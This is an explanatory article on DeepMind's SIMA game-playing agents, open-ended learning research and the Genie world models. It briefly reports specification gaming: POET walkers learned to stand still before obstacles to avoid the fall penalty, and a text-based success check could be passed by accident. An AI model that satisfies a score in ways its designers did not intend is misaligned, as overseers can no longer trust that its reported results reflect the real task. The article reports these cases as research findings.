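# SIMA game-playing agents and self-improvement in generated worlds

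## What it means for an agent to set and score its own tasks

SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, is a series of AI systems from Google DeepMind that play 3D video games by following instructions in ordinary language. A SIMA agent sees only the picture on the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. DeepMind presented the first version in March 2024 and its successor, SIMA 2, in November 2025. SIMA 2 is built around a version of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and can discuss a goal and plan towards it as well as carry out single commands.

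*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the agent could also learn new skills in a game it had never trained on, without human demonstrations. In a repeating loop, one Gemini model set tasks, the agent attempted them, another Gemini model scored the attempts, and the agent trained on the scored results. Some of this practice took place in worlds that another neural network, Genie 3, generated frame by frame as the agent moved through them. Researchers had worked towards such loops for years before SIMA, mostly in much simpler worlds.

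### Basic terms

An agent is a system that observes an environment, acts in it, and is judged by the results. In ASKA, a game about building up a Viking village, a SIMA agent observes video frames and acts by pressing keys and moving the mouse. The agent's policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. If the agent is told to gather wood and sees a tree in the distance, a good policy outputs the key press for walking forward. A trajectory is the record of the frames and actions in one attempt at a task.

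The two main ways to train a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Imitation learning adjusts the policy until its actions match those of recorded players. If players who were told "Go to the campfire" walked to the campfire, the agent learns to do the same. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. In an old Atari game, the points counter can supply the reward. Imitation learning requires human recordings and offers no direct way to outperform the people in them. Reinforcement learning works without recordings, but someone has to decide where the reward comes from.

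A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text. For example, it might describe a screenshot as showing the player next to a furnace with no ore. Such a model can contain a lot of information about a game without ever having played it. SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model trained further to output actions as well.

A world model predicts what an environment will show next, given what has happened and the action taken. For example, it can take a picture of a forest path and the command to turn left, and produce the view to the left. A game engine computes that view from stored shapes and rules, whereas a world model uses patterns learned from data. A world model that runs continuously and responds to a player's key presses produces a generated world.

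A held-out environment is one that developers keep out of training to test generalisation. The SIMA Team held out ASKA and Minecraft, which test different things. ASKA only went on early-access sale in June 2024, so it was new to the agent and nearly new to the underlying Gemini model. The internet has a lot of material about Minecraft, so that game tested whether knowledge from text and video would carry over into play.

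### Choosing tasks and judging success

The rules of chess and Go define the goal and determine who has won. Minecraft has no fixed storyline or required ending, so an agent left alone in such a world needs a way to decide which task to try next and to tell whether it succeeded. The SIMA Team notes that, until recently, reinforcement learning researchers had largely avoided both questions.

Choosing useful tasks and judging success are both difficult. A beginner who practises killing the final boss fails every time, and identical failures provide no training signal. Practising a single step forward is no better, because every attempt succeeds. Between these extremes are endless tasks that an agent could learn but nobody would care about. Success is hard to judge because commercial games have no built-in check for goals such as building a decent shelter, and an agent trained on a substitute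 check will optimise for that check, including its faults.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, the roughness of the ground. The algorithm starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

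1. It copies courses whose walkers already do well and randomly alters the numbers.
2. It trains each walker further on its own course.
3. At intervals it tries out walkers from other courses, and replaces the resident walker if a visitor scores higher.

The algorithm keeps a new course only if the walker inherited from the parent course scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. Among the remaining courses, it gives priority to the most unusual.

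The researchers wrote the scoring formula by hand. It adds points for forward movement, deducts a little for tilting and motor effort, and gives −100 for a fall. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points. To test whether detours through other courses mattered, the researchers took three hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each, five times over. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to advance to the first serious obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A training schedule that led gradually and directly towards the same courses also failed. So the detours through other courses helped POET solve the hard ones. The stationary walkers are an early, small example of an agent satisfying a score in a way its designers had not wanted. The follow-up paper,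 *Enhanced POET* (2020), said the original still faced the field's old difficulty of balancing creativity against optimisation.

POET could vary its courses only along the dimensions its programmers had listed, so its simulator could never produce a door, a lake to swim in or a game of chess. Jeff Clune, who helped develop POET, treated this as the central limitation in *AI-GAs* (2019). He proposed AI-generating algorithms, systems that would produce general AI by learning everything that researchers now design by hand. The proposal had three pillars: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments to learn in. Clune considered the third the hardest and least studied. He pointed out that no amount of self-play at Go yields an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the board never changes.

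Clune's remedy was a way to describe any possible learning environment. He called such a scheme "Darwin Complete", by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can run any computation. A neural network could serve as the generator, because recurrent networks are Turing complete and so could in principle output entire 3D worlds with sound and touch. Clune acknowledged that a space containing every environment may be too large to search, and that it might be wiser to stay within a simulator of ordinary physics. He also did not know what reward the generator should receive. He tentatively suggested favouring worlds in which agents from earlier worlds learn faster than beginners but still have something to learn. He considered how to keep the results relevant to humans a major open question.

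DeepMind sought a wide variety of tasks within a conventional simulator. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, where each task combines a 3D landscape, a game and a set of other players. The game gives every player a goal made of simple statements such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow sphere", joined by "and" and "or". The simulator tracks the position of everything, so it can check each goal at every moment and give a reward of 1 whenever the goal holds.

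XLand filtered its computer-generated tasks before training on them. A task passed only if the agent seldom scored very high on it, the agent reliably beat a control player that acted at random, and the random player did badly. Ten trial episodes per player were enough to estimate this, and the thresholds changed during training. When Stooke and colleagues removed only this filter, performance fell by about 65 percent. The final agent earned some reward on every held-out test task that a human could solve, and it could play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag without having trained on them.

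*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), introduced the agent's successor, AdA (for "adaptive agent"). The team added rules to XLand for how objects react with each other. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for instance, both vanish and something else appears. Some of these rules were hidden, so the agent had to experiment to discover them. The largest training pool held 25 billion tasks. One selection method kept an archive of the tasks where the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and replaced the least useful task when a better one became available. This method clearly outperformed choosing tasks at random.

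After training, AdA improved over repeated tries at an unfamiliar task within minutes, using only its memory, with no further change to its network. On 30 hand-made tasks, its scores rose with practice about as steeply as those of human players, though the humans complained of lag that may have held them back. AdA failed a task that people solved, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand, which shows that a generator can produce billions of tasks and still leave some kinds of problem almost uncovered.

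Large language models offered another source of tasks. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Minecraft and used it both to set tasks and to judge whether they were complete. Voyager sends GPT-4 a text description of the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and past successes and failures, and asks for a next task that is new but not too hard. GPT-4 then writes a short program to carry out the task and revises it using error messages and feedback from the game. A separate instance of GPT-4 reads the resulting state and decides whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager saves the program in a library of skills for reuse. If four rounds of revision fail, Voyager moves on to another task.

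Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It was also the only one to make a diamond tool, which it did in one run out of three. In a new world, it solved four new tasks in every trial, and its skill library also helped another agent that was given access to it. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything Voyager learned was stored in the library. Voyager acted through a programming interface with built-in commands for walking, mining and crafting, instead of looking at the screen and pressing keys, so it avoided most of what makes the game hard for a SIMA agent.

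*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model more narrowly, to judge which tasks are interesting. It addresses the problem that an agent can learn forever without learning anything worthwhile, for example by arranging silverware in slightly different patterns. The system first measures learning progress, meaning how much the agent's success rate on each task has recently changed. It then gives a language model the list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to predict which others a person would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, the system cuts that task's chance of selection to a thousandth of what it was. The rationale is that people write constantly about what interests them, so a model trained on their writing has learned a sense of what is interesting that no hand-made formula for novelty had captured.

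In a test on Crafter, a 2D game modelled on Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting the same material several times, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. However, the researchers had themselves labelled the tasks as interesting or boring, so this result mainly shows that the language model could reproduce their labels.

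*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up to OMNI, removed the fixed list of tasks. A model is given a few related tasks from an archive, invents a new one and writes the code for an environment to practise it in. A second check compares the new task with the most similar ones already in the archive to determine whether it is interestingly different. This check comes afterwards because the whole archive does not fit into the model's input, and because a model can often recognise a good idea more easily than produce one. Writing environments as code brought the space of possible worlds much closer to what Clune had asked for.

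These projects automated the choice of tasks much faster than the judgement of success. POET, XLand and OMNI's Crafter experiment all used program code to check whether a task was done. Such code is reliable for what it measures, but it limits the agent to goals that somebody can express in code. Voyager used a language model to judge success, though that model received an accurate text description of the game. SIMA 2 observes the game only through pixels, and a model judges its success from the video.

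### A definition of open-endedness

All of these projects describe their aim as open-endedness, a term from the study of artificial life and evolution that researchers had used in many ways. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, all at Google DeepMind, proposed a formal definition. They picture a system that turns out a sequence of artifacts, which might be scientific papers, Go strategies or successive versions of an agent. An observer studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and then predicts the one that will appear at a later time $T$. The error of that prediction is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over chance. The system shows novelty if

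$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and it is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable to her. Novelty means that, however much she has seen, for any future artifact there will be a later one that is harder for her to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

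Suppose a viewer follows an agent's weekly progress in a survival game and predicts what it will be able to do in later weeks. After week 5, her error is 4 for week 10 and 7 for week 20. The error is larger for the more distant week, as novelty requires. After week 15, her error for week 20 has dropped to 3. Watching the extra ten weeks has improved her prediction, as learnability requires.

The two conditions exclude different kinds of pointless variety. A television showing random static is learnable, but it offers nothing new once the viewer has grasped that it is static. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the viewer keeps being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues also stress that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse can learn nothing from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering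 student can learn a great deal, and an alien with complete knowledge of aerodynamics would find nothing new in them. The answer also depends on the time span. AdA's novelty levels off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended only up to that point.

The definition requires some later artifact to be less predictable but does not specify by how much, so a system whose surprises shrink towards nothing could still qualify. A system can also keep producing novelties and still have large gaps in its abilities. Hughes and colleagues classify AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended, and note that other researchers found strategies that amateurs could learn and that beat re-creations of its successor, AlphaZero.

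They argue from this definition that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, do not become open-ended by training on a fixed body of data, because an observer who had fully modelled that data would eventually have nothing left to learn from them. Discovery is also hard to learn from fixed data, since making something new for an observer requires adapting to what that observer has already seen. AlphaGo, POET and AdA are open-ended, but each only within one small domain. They therefore propose combining the two approaches, using foundation models to steer the search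 towards things that people care about.

How much this proves depends on what counts as a task. If the system must outdo everyone at making new discoveries, the conclusion follows almost from the definition. If the tasks include only things people can already do, a system might beat them at every one and then discover nothing new. The claim about data is a forecast. Hughes and colleagues concede that whatever a future superhuman system had learned from would, in hindsight, amount to a dataset, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. They also concede that the data is not strictly fixed, since developers keep retraining foundation models on new data, some of which comes from the models' own use.

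One route the paper outlines closely resembles the later SIMA 2 loop. Learned world models such as Genie, together with learned reward models, could supply an agent with an endless and growing range of tasks. A model would act as a "proxy observer", standing in for the human who is meant to judge what is new and interesting. The paper warns that, for all of these routes, people who no longer understand what a system produces cannot give it informed guidance, and that by definition the system is then no longer open-ended for them.

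### Three meanings of self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" runs through this literature, and it covers at least three things that differ a good deal in their consequences.

The most modest form of self-improvement is practice. An agent attempts tasks, receives rewards and gets better at tasks of that kind, as POET's walkers and the XLand agents did, but the procedure that trains it doesn't change. An agent that gets faster at chopping wood after doing it a thousand times has improved in this sense.

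The word can also mean that a model trains on material that it or another model has produced. Hughes and colleagues list several examples from language models, including one in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, then learns from the revisions, and another in which a model grades its own responses. This reduces the need for human examples, but errors in the model's output or grading can pass into the next round, and some researchers have warned that models trained repeatedly on generated data deteriorate. Practice and training on one's own output often occur together, as when an agent learns from recordings of its own best attempts at chopping wood.

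Recursive self-improvement is the most far-reaching of the three. A system gets better at improving itself or its successors, so each round of improvement can make the next more effective. The woodcutting agent, for example, would devise a better training algorithm or a better way of choosing exercises, then use it to build a more capable agent that repeats the process. Clune's AI-generating algorithms point in this direction because they would learn the learning algorithm as well as the skill. A rising score on a set of game tasks is not evidence of recursive self-improvement, since ordinary practice produces the same rise. One would have to show that the improvement process had become more effective, for instance that a later agent learns an unfamiliar game from less experience than an earlier one needed because of changes the earlier one made.

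The SIMA Team use "open-ended self-improvement" to mean that SIMA 2 learns new skills in a new environment from tasks and rewards that Gemini supplies. The agent practises these tasks and trains on the experience it generates. The team describe the agent getting better at the game, but don't mention any improvement in how Gemini sets tasks or judges the results.

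## 2024: SIMA learns to follow instructions in many games

The first SIMA agent, which DeepMind now calls SIMA 1, learned by imitating recordings of human players. It did not set itself tasks or learn from its own attempts. SIMA 2 has since replaced it, so SIMA 1's success rates don't show what such agents can do today. SIMA 2 kept SIMA 1's interface, its ways of collecting data and most of its environments.

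DeepMind's Atari agents learned to raise the score of one game at a time, using a network that, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), processed only the pixels and that score. AlphaStar learned to win at the strategy game StarCraft II and reached the level of human grandmasters. SIMA "isn't trained to win, it's trained to do what it's told", Tim Harley, a research engineer on the project, said in Ars Technica's *Google’s new gaming AI aims past “superhuman opponent” and at “obedient partner”* (2024). SIMA 1 has no score to raise, and instead tries to follow a user's instructions, such as "climb the ladder" or "open the map".

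*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced an agent that carried out short text commands in Minecraft with mouse and keyboard. The new step in SIMA 1 was to have one agent do this across many commercial games that its developers had not written. SIMA 1 has no access to a game's source code or internal data, and it plays in real time, at 30 frames per second, whereas some other projects slow the game down to give the agent time to compute. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, later called real-time play from vision alone "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

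The interface is the same in every game, so the agent can start on a new one with little engineering work. However, the researchers had to find their own ways to judge whether it had succeeded.

### The environments

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), names nine games from eight studios. The technical report, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), covers all of these except Eco and Space Engineers, and adds four environments built for research. The main agent trained on five of the games and all four research environments.

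| Environment | What the player does | Use in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Goat Simulator 3 | Causes mayhem as a goat | Training and measured tests |
| No Man's Sky | Explores planets and flies a spaceship | Training and measured tests |
| Satisfactory | Builds factories on an alien planet | Training and measured tests |
| Valheim | Gathers, builds and fights in a Viking world | Training and measured tests |
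| Teardown | Breaks through destructible buildings | Training |
| Hydroneer | Mines and builds | Outside the main agent's training |
| Wobbly Life | Takes jobs and drives around an island | Outside the main agent's training |
| Construction Lab | Builds sculptures from blocks | Training and measured tests |
| Playhouse | Handles toys and household objects | Training and measured tests |
| WorldLab | Moves objects and works simple mechanisms | Training and measured tests |
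| ProcTHOR | Moves through computer-generated rooms | Training |

### Recording people at play

DeepMind collected its recordings in two ways. Some people played freely, then watched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to what they did. Others worked in pairs, where a setter watched the screen and gave instructions and a solver followed them using the controls.

The setter-solver method came from an earlier DeepMind project, described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). The company's Interactive Agents Group put pairs of people into a simulated playroom with toys and furniture. The setter saw a general prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around the room, and typed a specific instruction. In one episode the setter typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a toy aeroplane, but the solver lifted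 a keyboard, which also fitted the description. The group collected 320,144 different instructions in 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes each, using 24 basic prompts with some optional additions.

The prompts were a compromise between free play and full scripts. The follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), explains that people left to do as they like tend to fall into a few habits. They also take simple abilities for granted, such as recognising an object, so they rarely demonstrate them plainly. Full scripts would require researchers to foresee every situation worth recording. With prompts and some free-form instructions, the team gathered almost three years of play, and the resulting agent succeeded in 75 percent of its interactions with cooperative people. All of this took place in one kind of simulated house.

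*SIMA 2*, which reuses both ways of recording, explains the advantage of recording players in pairs. An instruction written afterwards describes the player's behaviour but did not cause it. Suppose a player in Valheim is walking towards a hill, passes some raspberries and picks them. The later label "pick raspberries" may cover several seconds in which the player was only heading for the hill. If a setter asks for raspberries during the same walk, the solver turns towards the bush. That recording shows an instruction changing what the player does, which is the connection an instructable agent has to learn. Free play is still useful because it captures varied and natural behaviour that a setter might never think to request.

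### From pixels and words to key presses

SIMA 1 is a chain of neural networks. The first are encoders, which turn raw input into lists of numbers that later networks can use. Two of the encoders handle vision, and both had learned from other data before DeepMind trained them further on its game recordings.

The image encoder, SPARC, takes in the current frame. Like many image-text models, it learns by matching whole pictures to whole captions, but it also groups patches of a picture by the word they resemble, as *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024) describes. Given a photograph with the caption "a goat beside a red car", it learns which patches go with "goat" and which with "car". This suits an agent that has to find a particular object on a crowded screen. The video encoder comes from Phenaki, a model that predicts the next frames of a video, and supplies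 information about movement that a single frame lacks.

A third encoder processes the instruction. Unlike the others, it was trained from scratch, so SIMA 1 learned language only from the annotations on its game recordings.

The outputs of all three go into a set of transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer relates parts of its input to one another, for instance the word "ladder" to the region of the screen that matters for it. One of these transformers also keeps a memory of earlier moments, so the agent can account for things that have left the screen. A final network, the policy, turns the result into key presses and mouse movements, eight actions at a time. The design builds on the agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), another of DeepMind's playroom projects, but SIMA 1 learned from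 recorded human play and received no rewards.

An agent that starts with imitation avoids a long early period of repeating the same failures. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of an untrained agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A human judge would have to watch about a thousand attempts to see one worth rewarding.

SIMA 1's form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of the one the human took. The 2021 playroom project wrote the quantity to minimise as

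$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{K}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with network weights $\theta$, $a_{n,t}$ is the action the human took at time $t$ in recording $n$, and $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything visible up to then. $B$ is the number of recordings in a batch and $K$ the length of the stretch used for training. If the policy gave the human's key press a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the total. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

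This formula doesn't measure whether the agent completes the task. It also covers only the situations that people got into while playing. A small mistake can put the agent in a situation that isn't in the recordings, where it has no example to copy.

An agent trained this way has another weakness, which Lifshitz and colleagues met in Minecraft. It often ignores its instruction and does what players usually do in that situation. In front of a tree most players chop, so the agent chops, even if the user has asked for the map. SIMA 1 corrects for this with classifier-free guidance, a technique borrowed from image generators. At each step the network computes its scores for the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

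$$f_{\text{guided}} = f_{\text{with}} + \lambda\,(f_{\text{with}} - f_{\text{without}}).$$

The scores $f$ are logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that with the instruction "open the map", chopping scores 2.0 and the map key scores 1.5. Without any instruction, chopping scores 2.5 and the map key scores −0.5. The unguided agent would be about 1.6 times as likely to chop as to open the map. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores become 1.5 for chopping and 3.5 for the map key, so the agent is about seven times as likely to open the map as to chop. To learn to produce both sets of scores, the network needs some training examples without an instruction, so STEVE-1 blanked out the goal in a tenth of them.

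DeepMind tested SIMA 1 without guidance in three research environments. It performed worse than with guidance, but still much better than an agent with no language input. So SIMA 1 had already learned to link words to actions by imitation, and guidance strengthened that link.

### How well it followed instructions

DeepMind evaluated SIMA 1 on about 600 basic skills, including turning left, climbing a ladder and opening a menu. The tests contained 1,485 tasks, most of which a player could finish in about ten seconds. Each task had a saved starting point, an instruction and a criterion for success. The researchers judged success in three ways, which Marino, a member of the SIMA Team, compares in the talk *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents* (2024).

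In the research environments, a program could read the simulator's internal state and check, for example, whether an object had risen off the ground. This is accurate and automatic. Commercial games don't expose their state, but many display a message when something happens. If the instruction was to collect raspberries, text-recognition software could look for the word "raspberries" on the screen. This is also cheap, but it works only for events that the game reports in text. For other tasks, such as going upstairs, people watched a video of the attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. Human judges can assess almost any task, but they cost far more.

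An agent could also pass the text check by accident while doing something else, because the check counted a task as complete as soon as the right words appeared. DeepMind later required the text to stay on screen for several seconds in applicable tasks.

Success rates varied widely between environments and skills. *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the agent completed 40 percent of its tasks in Goat Simulator 3. To explain the weaker skills, Marino hypothesized that the agent struggled with tasks that required precise control. Harley attributed the errors to perception as much as control, telling CNET that all the errors the team saw concerned "more of the fine-grained understanding".

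DeepMind compared SIMA 1 with people on a subset of tasks in No Man's Sky. Human players succeeded 60 percent of the time, SIMA 1 34 percent, and a version of the agent without language 11 percent. The human players knew the game, so their 60 percent shows that the tasks or the judging were strict. The agent without language had no way to know what the user wanted, so it succeeded only through luck and habit. SIMA 1 closed a little under half of the gap between that agent and the human players.

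### Does practice in one game help in another?

The strongest result in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* is about transfer, the use in one game of something learned in another. DeepMind compared the main agent with specialist agents, each trained only on recordings from a single environment. The main agent outperformed the specialist in every environment, by 67 percent on average. This figure is relative, so if a specialist completed 30 tasks out of 100, an agent 67 percent better would complete 50.

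The specialists had the same pretrained vision encoders, so the encoders cannot explain the gap. A plausible reason is that the games have a lot in common despite their different graphics. Turning, walking and opening menus work similarly in most of them, and getting into a boat in one game resembles getting into a truck in another. But the main agent was also trained on more recordings than any specialist, so the comparison shows that data from other games helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from quantity.

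In a harder test, DeepMind trained each agent on all the environments but one, then tested it on the one left out. On average, these agents did nearly as well as specialists trained only on that environment. This was the best evidence in 2024 that an agent could carry skills into an unfamiliar game. However, the specialists were much weaker than the main agent, which scored 167 on a scale where a specialist scores 100. Agents trained without a game's recordings therefore performed at least two fifths worse on it than the main agent, on average. Results varied between environments.

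To check whether the tests depended on language, DeepMind also trained an agent without any instructions. The company called its behaviour "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere. It did much worse than SIMA 1 overall, which confirms that SIMA 1 was using its instructions and not just playing plausibly. Another version, without the pretrained vision encoders, also did worse than SIMA 1 in every environment, by varying amounts.

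### What SIMA 1 could not do

Marino compared SIMA 1 to language models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation, which sometimes showed general ability but were not yet dependable. *SIMA 2* lists more specific limits of SIMA 1, most of which follow from that agent's design.

SIMA 1 handled only short, direct commands because those made up its training data. Its vocabulary was limited to the words in the annotations, so if the players had always written "chop down a tree", it might fail when asked to "fell" one. Instructions could not include sketches or pictures. Its only output was key presses and mouse movements, so it could not answer questions, ask what the user meant, report that it had finished, or reason in words before acting. It often struggled with new situations and unfamiliar phrasing, and its success rates fell when DeepMind later ran it on a harder set of tests.

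The announcement in March 2024 gave "Find resources and build a camp" as an example of a task that future agents should be able to do. To follow that instruction, a player has to work out which materials a camp needs, look for them in a sensible order and notice when something is missing. SIMA 1 could gather wood if a person told it to, but the person had to do the planning.

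## 2024 to 2025: Genie generates worlds an agent can act in

Genie is a series of world models from Google DeepMind that generate playable environments from a picture or a written description. The company presented the first Genie in February 2024, Genie 2 in December 2024 and Genie 3 in August 2025. The SIMA agent could train only in worlds that DeepMind had licensed or built, and these models offered a way around that limit.

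### Why licensed games are a bottleneck

DeepMind needs an agreement with the studio for every commercial game it uses. Its engineers write scripts that install the game, start it, get through the main menu and load a saved position. Someone also has to play the game well enough to create those positions. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* reports that each running copy of a game needs its own graphics processor, so the team could not run hundreds or thousands of copies at once, as reinforcement learning researchers often do. By late 2025, SIMA 2 had ten training environments, three of them built for research.

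The main benefit of a world model is variety. A new environment takes only a new prompt, and researchers can also start many attempts from the same picture and see what follows from different actions. But generated worlds do not necessarily take less computing power to run. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) notes that such models often need many graphics processors to simulate one scene in real time.

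In early 2024, the SIMA team doubted that agents would soon be able to act in generated worlds. Their report on SIMA 1 described learned simulators as hard to extend to varied, visually complex worlds that must stay consistent for long periods. SIMA 1 used a video model to help it perceive movement, but it never acted inside generated video.

### How the first Genie worked

Most earlier world models learned from recordings that included the player's actions. The internet has a lot of game video, but hardly any of it records which buttons the player pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found a way to train a world model on video alone. They collected clips of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape seen from the side, and filtered them down to 30,000 hours at 10 frames per second and 160 × 90 pixels. They then trained three networks.

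The tokenizer compresses the video by replacing small patches of each frame with tokens, which are entries from a learned list of 1,024 codes. A decoder can turn the tokens back into a picture. Predicting tokens takes much less computation than predicting every pixel.

The latent action model works out what the player might have done between one frame and the next. Its encoder $E$ looks at the frames so far, $x_{1:t}$, and at the next frame, $x_{t+1}$, and picks one of eight action codes. Its decoder $D$ sees only the past frames and the codes, and has to reconstruct the next frame:

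$$a_t = E(x_{1:t},\,x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = D(x_{1:t},\,a_{1:t}).$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ as close as possible to the real frame. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so the encoder has to use those bits for whatever matters most and does not follow from the earlier frames. If a character is standing at the edge of a gap, for example, the earlier frames show the scenery but not whether the character will jump, so one code comes to mean "jump". The codes have no names, so a player has to learn what they do by trying them. Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept its meaning from one starting picture to another. In principle, a code could also capture another unpredictable change, such as an enemy turning around.

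The dynamics model, with about 10 billion parameters, predicts the next frame's tokens from past tokens and actions. During training, the researchers hid at least half the tokens and the model learned to fill them in. During play, it fills in a whole new frame over 25 passes.

To play, a person supplies a starting picture, which can be a photograph or a child's sketch, and picks an action numbered from 0 to 7. The dynamics model predicts the next frame, the decoder displays it, and the person picks another action. The encoder that inferred actions during training isn't needed, because the player provides them.

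This version of Genie was far too slow to train an agent in, and its memory was far too short. It produced about one frame per second and could hold only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, in memory. Bruce and colleagues did use one part of it, the latent action model, to train an agent for CoinRun, an existing platform game. The model labelled videos of expert play with its action codes, and a policy learned to predict those labels. With only 200 examples of the experts' real actions to translate the codes into controls, this policy scored as well as one trained entirely on the real actions. The codes therefore corresponded to useful actions, but the experiment did not test whether an agent could learn inside a generated world.

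### What Genie 2 and Genie 3 changed

Genie 2 moved from flat platform games to 3D worlds and replaced the eight unnamed codes with ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. It generates each world from a single image. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Genie 2* as a latent diffusion model, which generates each frame in compressed form by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. They made the picture respond more strongly to the controls with classifier-free guidance, the technique that strengthened the effect of instructions on SIMA 1's actions. Their examples came from a version too slow for live play, but a faster version ran in real time at lower quality. They also published some failures, including one in which a ghost appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing.

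Genie 3 generates worlds from text in real time and at much higher quality. A user can also type in changes while the world is running, such as adding rain or a character.

| | Genie | Genie 2 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 2D platform games | 3D | 3D, including photorealistic |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 | Undisclosed at launch | 720p |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only at lower quality | 24 frames per second |
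| Duration | No figure given | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds in the examples | A few minutes |
| Memory | 16 frames | About 10 seconds | Up to a minute |
| Parameters | 10.7 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The memory figure for Genie 2 comes from TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), and the other figures come from DeepMind. Visual quality can fall before a session ends. When Starling Lab (2026), at Stanford, tried Genie 3 on a Dust Bowl scene, the scene stayed coherent for about thirty seconds before textures softened and shapes lost definition.

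DeepMind disclosed much less about Genie 3's design than about the first Genie's. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that the model generates one frame at a time, using earlier frames rather than a stored 3D map to keep a building looking the same when the player returns to it. They do not give the model's size, training data or detailed architecture, so outsiders cannot check how closely a generated world resembles the videos Genie 3 learned from, or whether those videos included games that SIMA had played.

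### SIMA as a test player

DeepMind put SIMA agents into these worlds before it trained any agents there. Using Genie 2, the researchers generated a forest scene with two houses and told the agent to open the red door or the blue one. In a cave with three archways, they told it to go up the stairs, go where the plants were, or take the middle door. They also tested Genie 2 by giving the agent instructions such as "Turn around" and "Go behind the house", which required the model to generate views that the starting image did not contain.

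For Genie 3, the team used a more recent SIMA agent. In a generated warehouse, its goals included walking to a red forklift and approaching a green trash compactor. Jack Parker-Holder, who co-led the announcement, said that the agent reached the goal "in all three cases", according to *DeepMind thinks its new Genie 3 world model presents a stepping stone* (2025). Three selected goals are weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, and all of these tasks mainly required finding something and walking to it. But the results do show that an agent trained in ordinary games could act in a generated world without modification.

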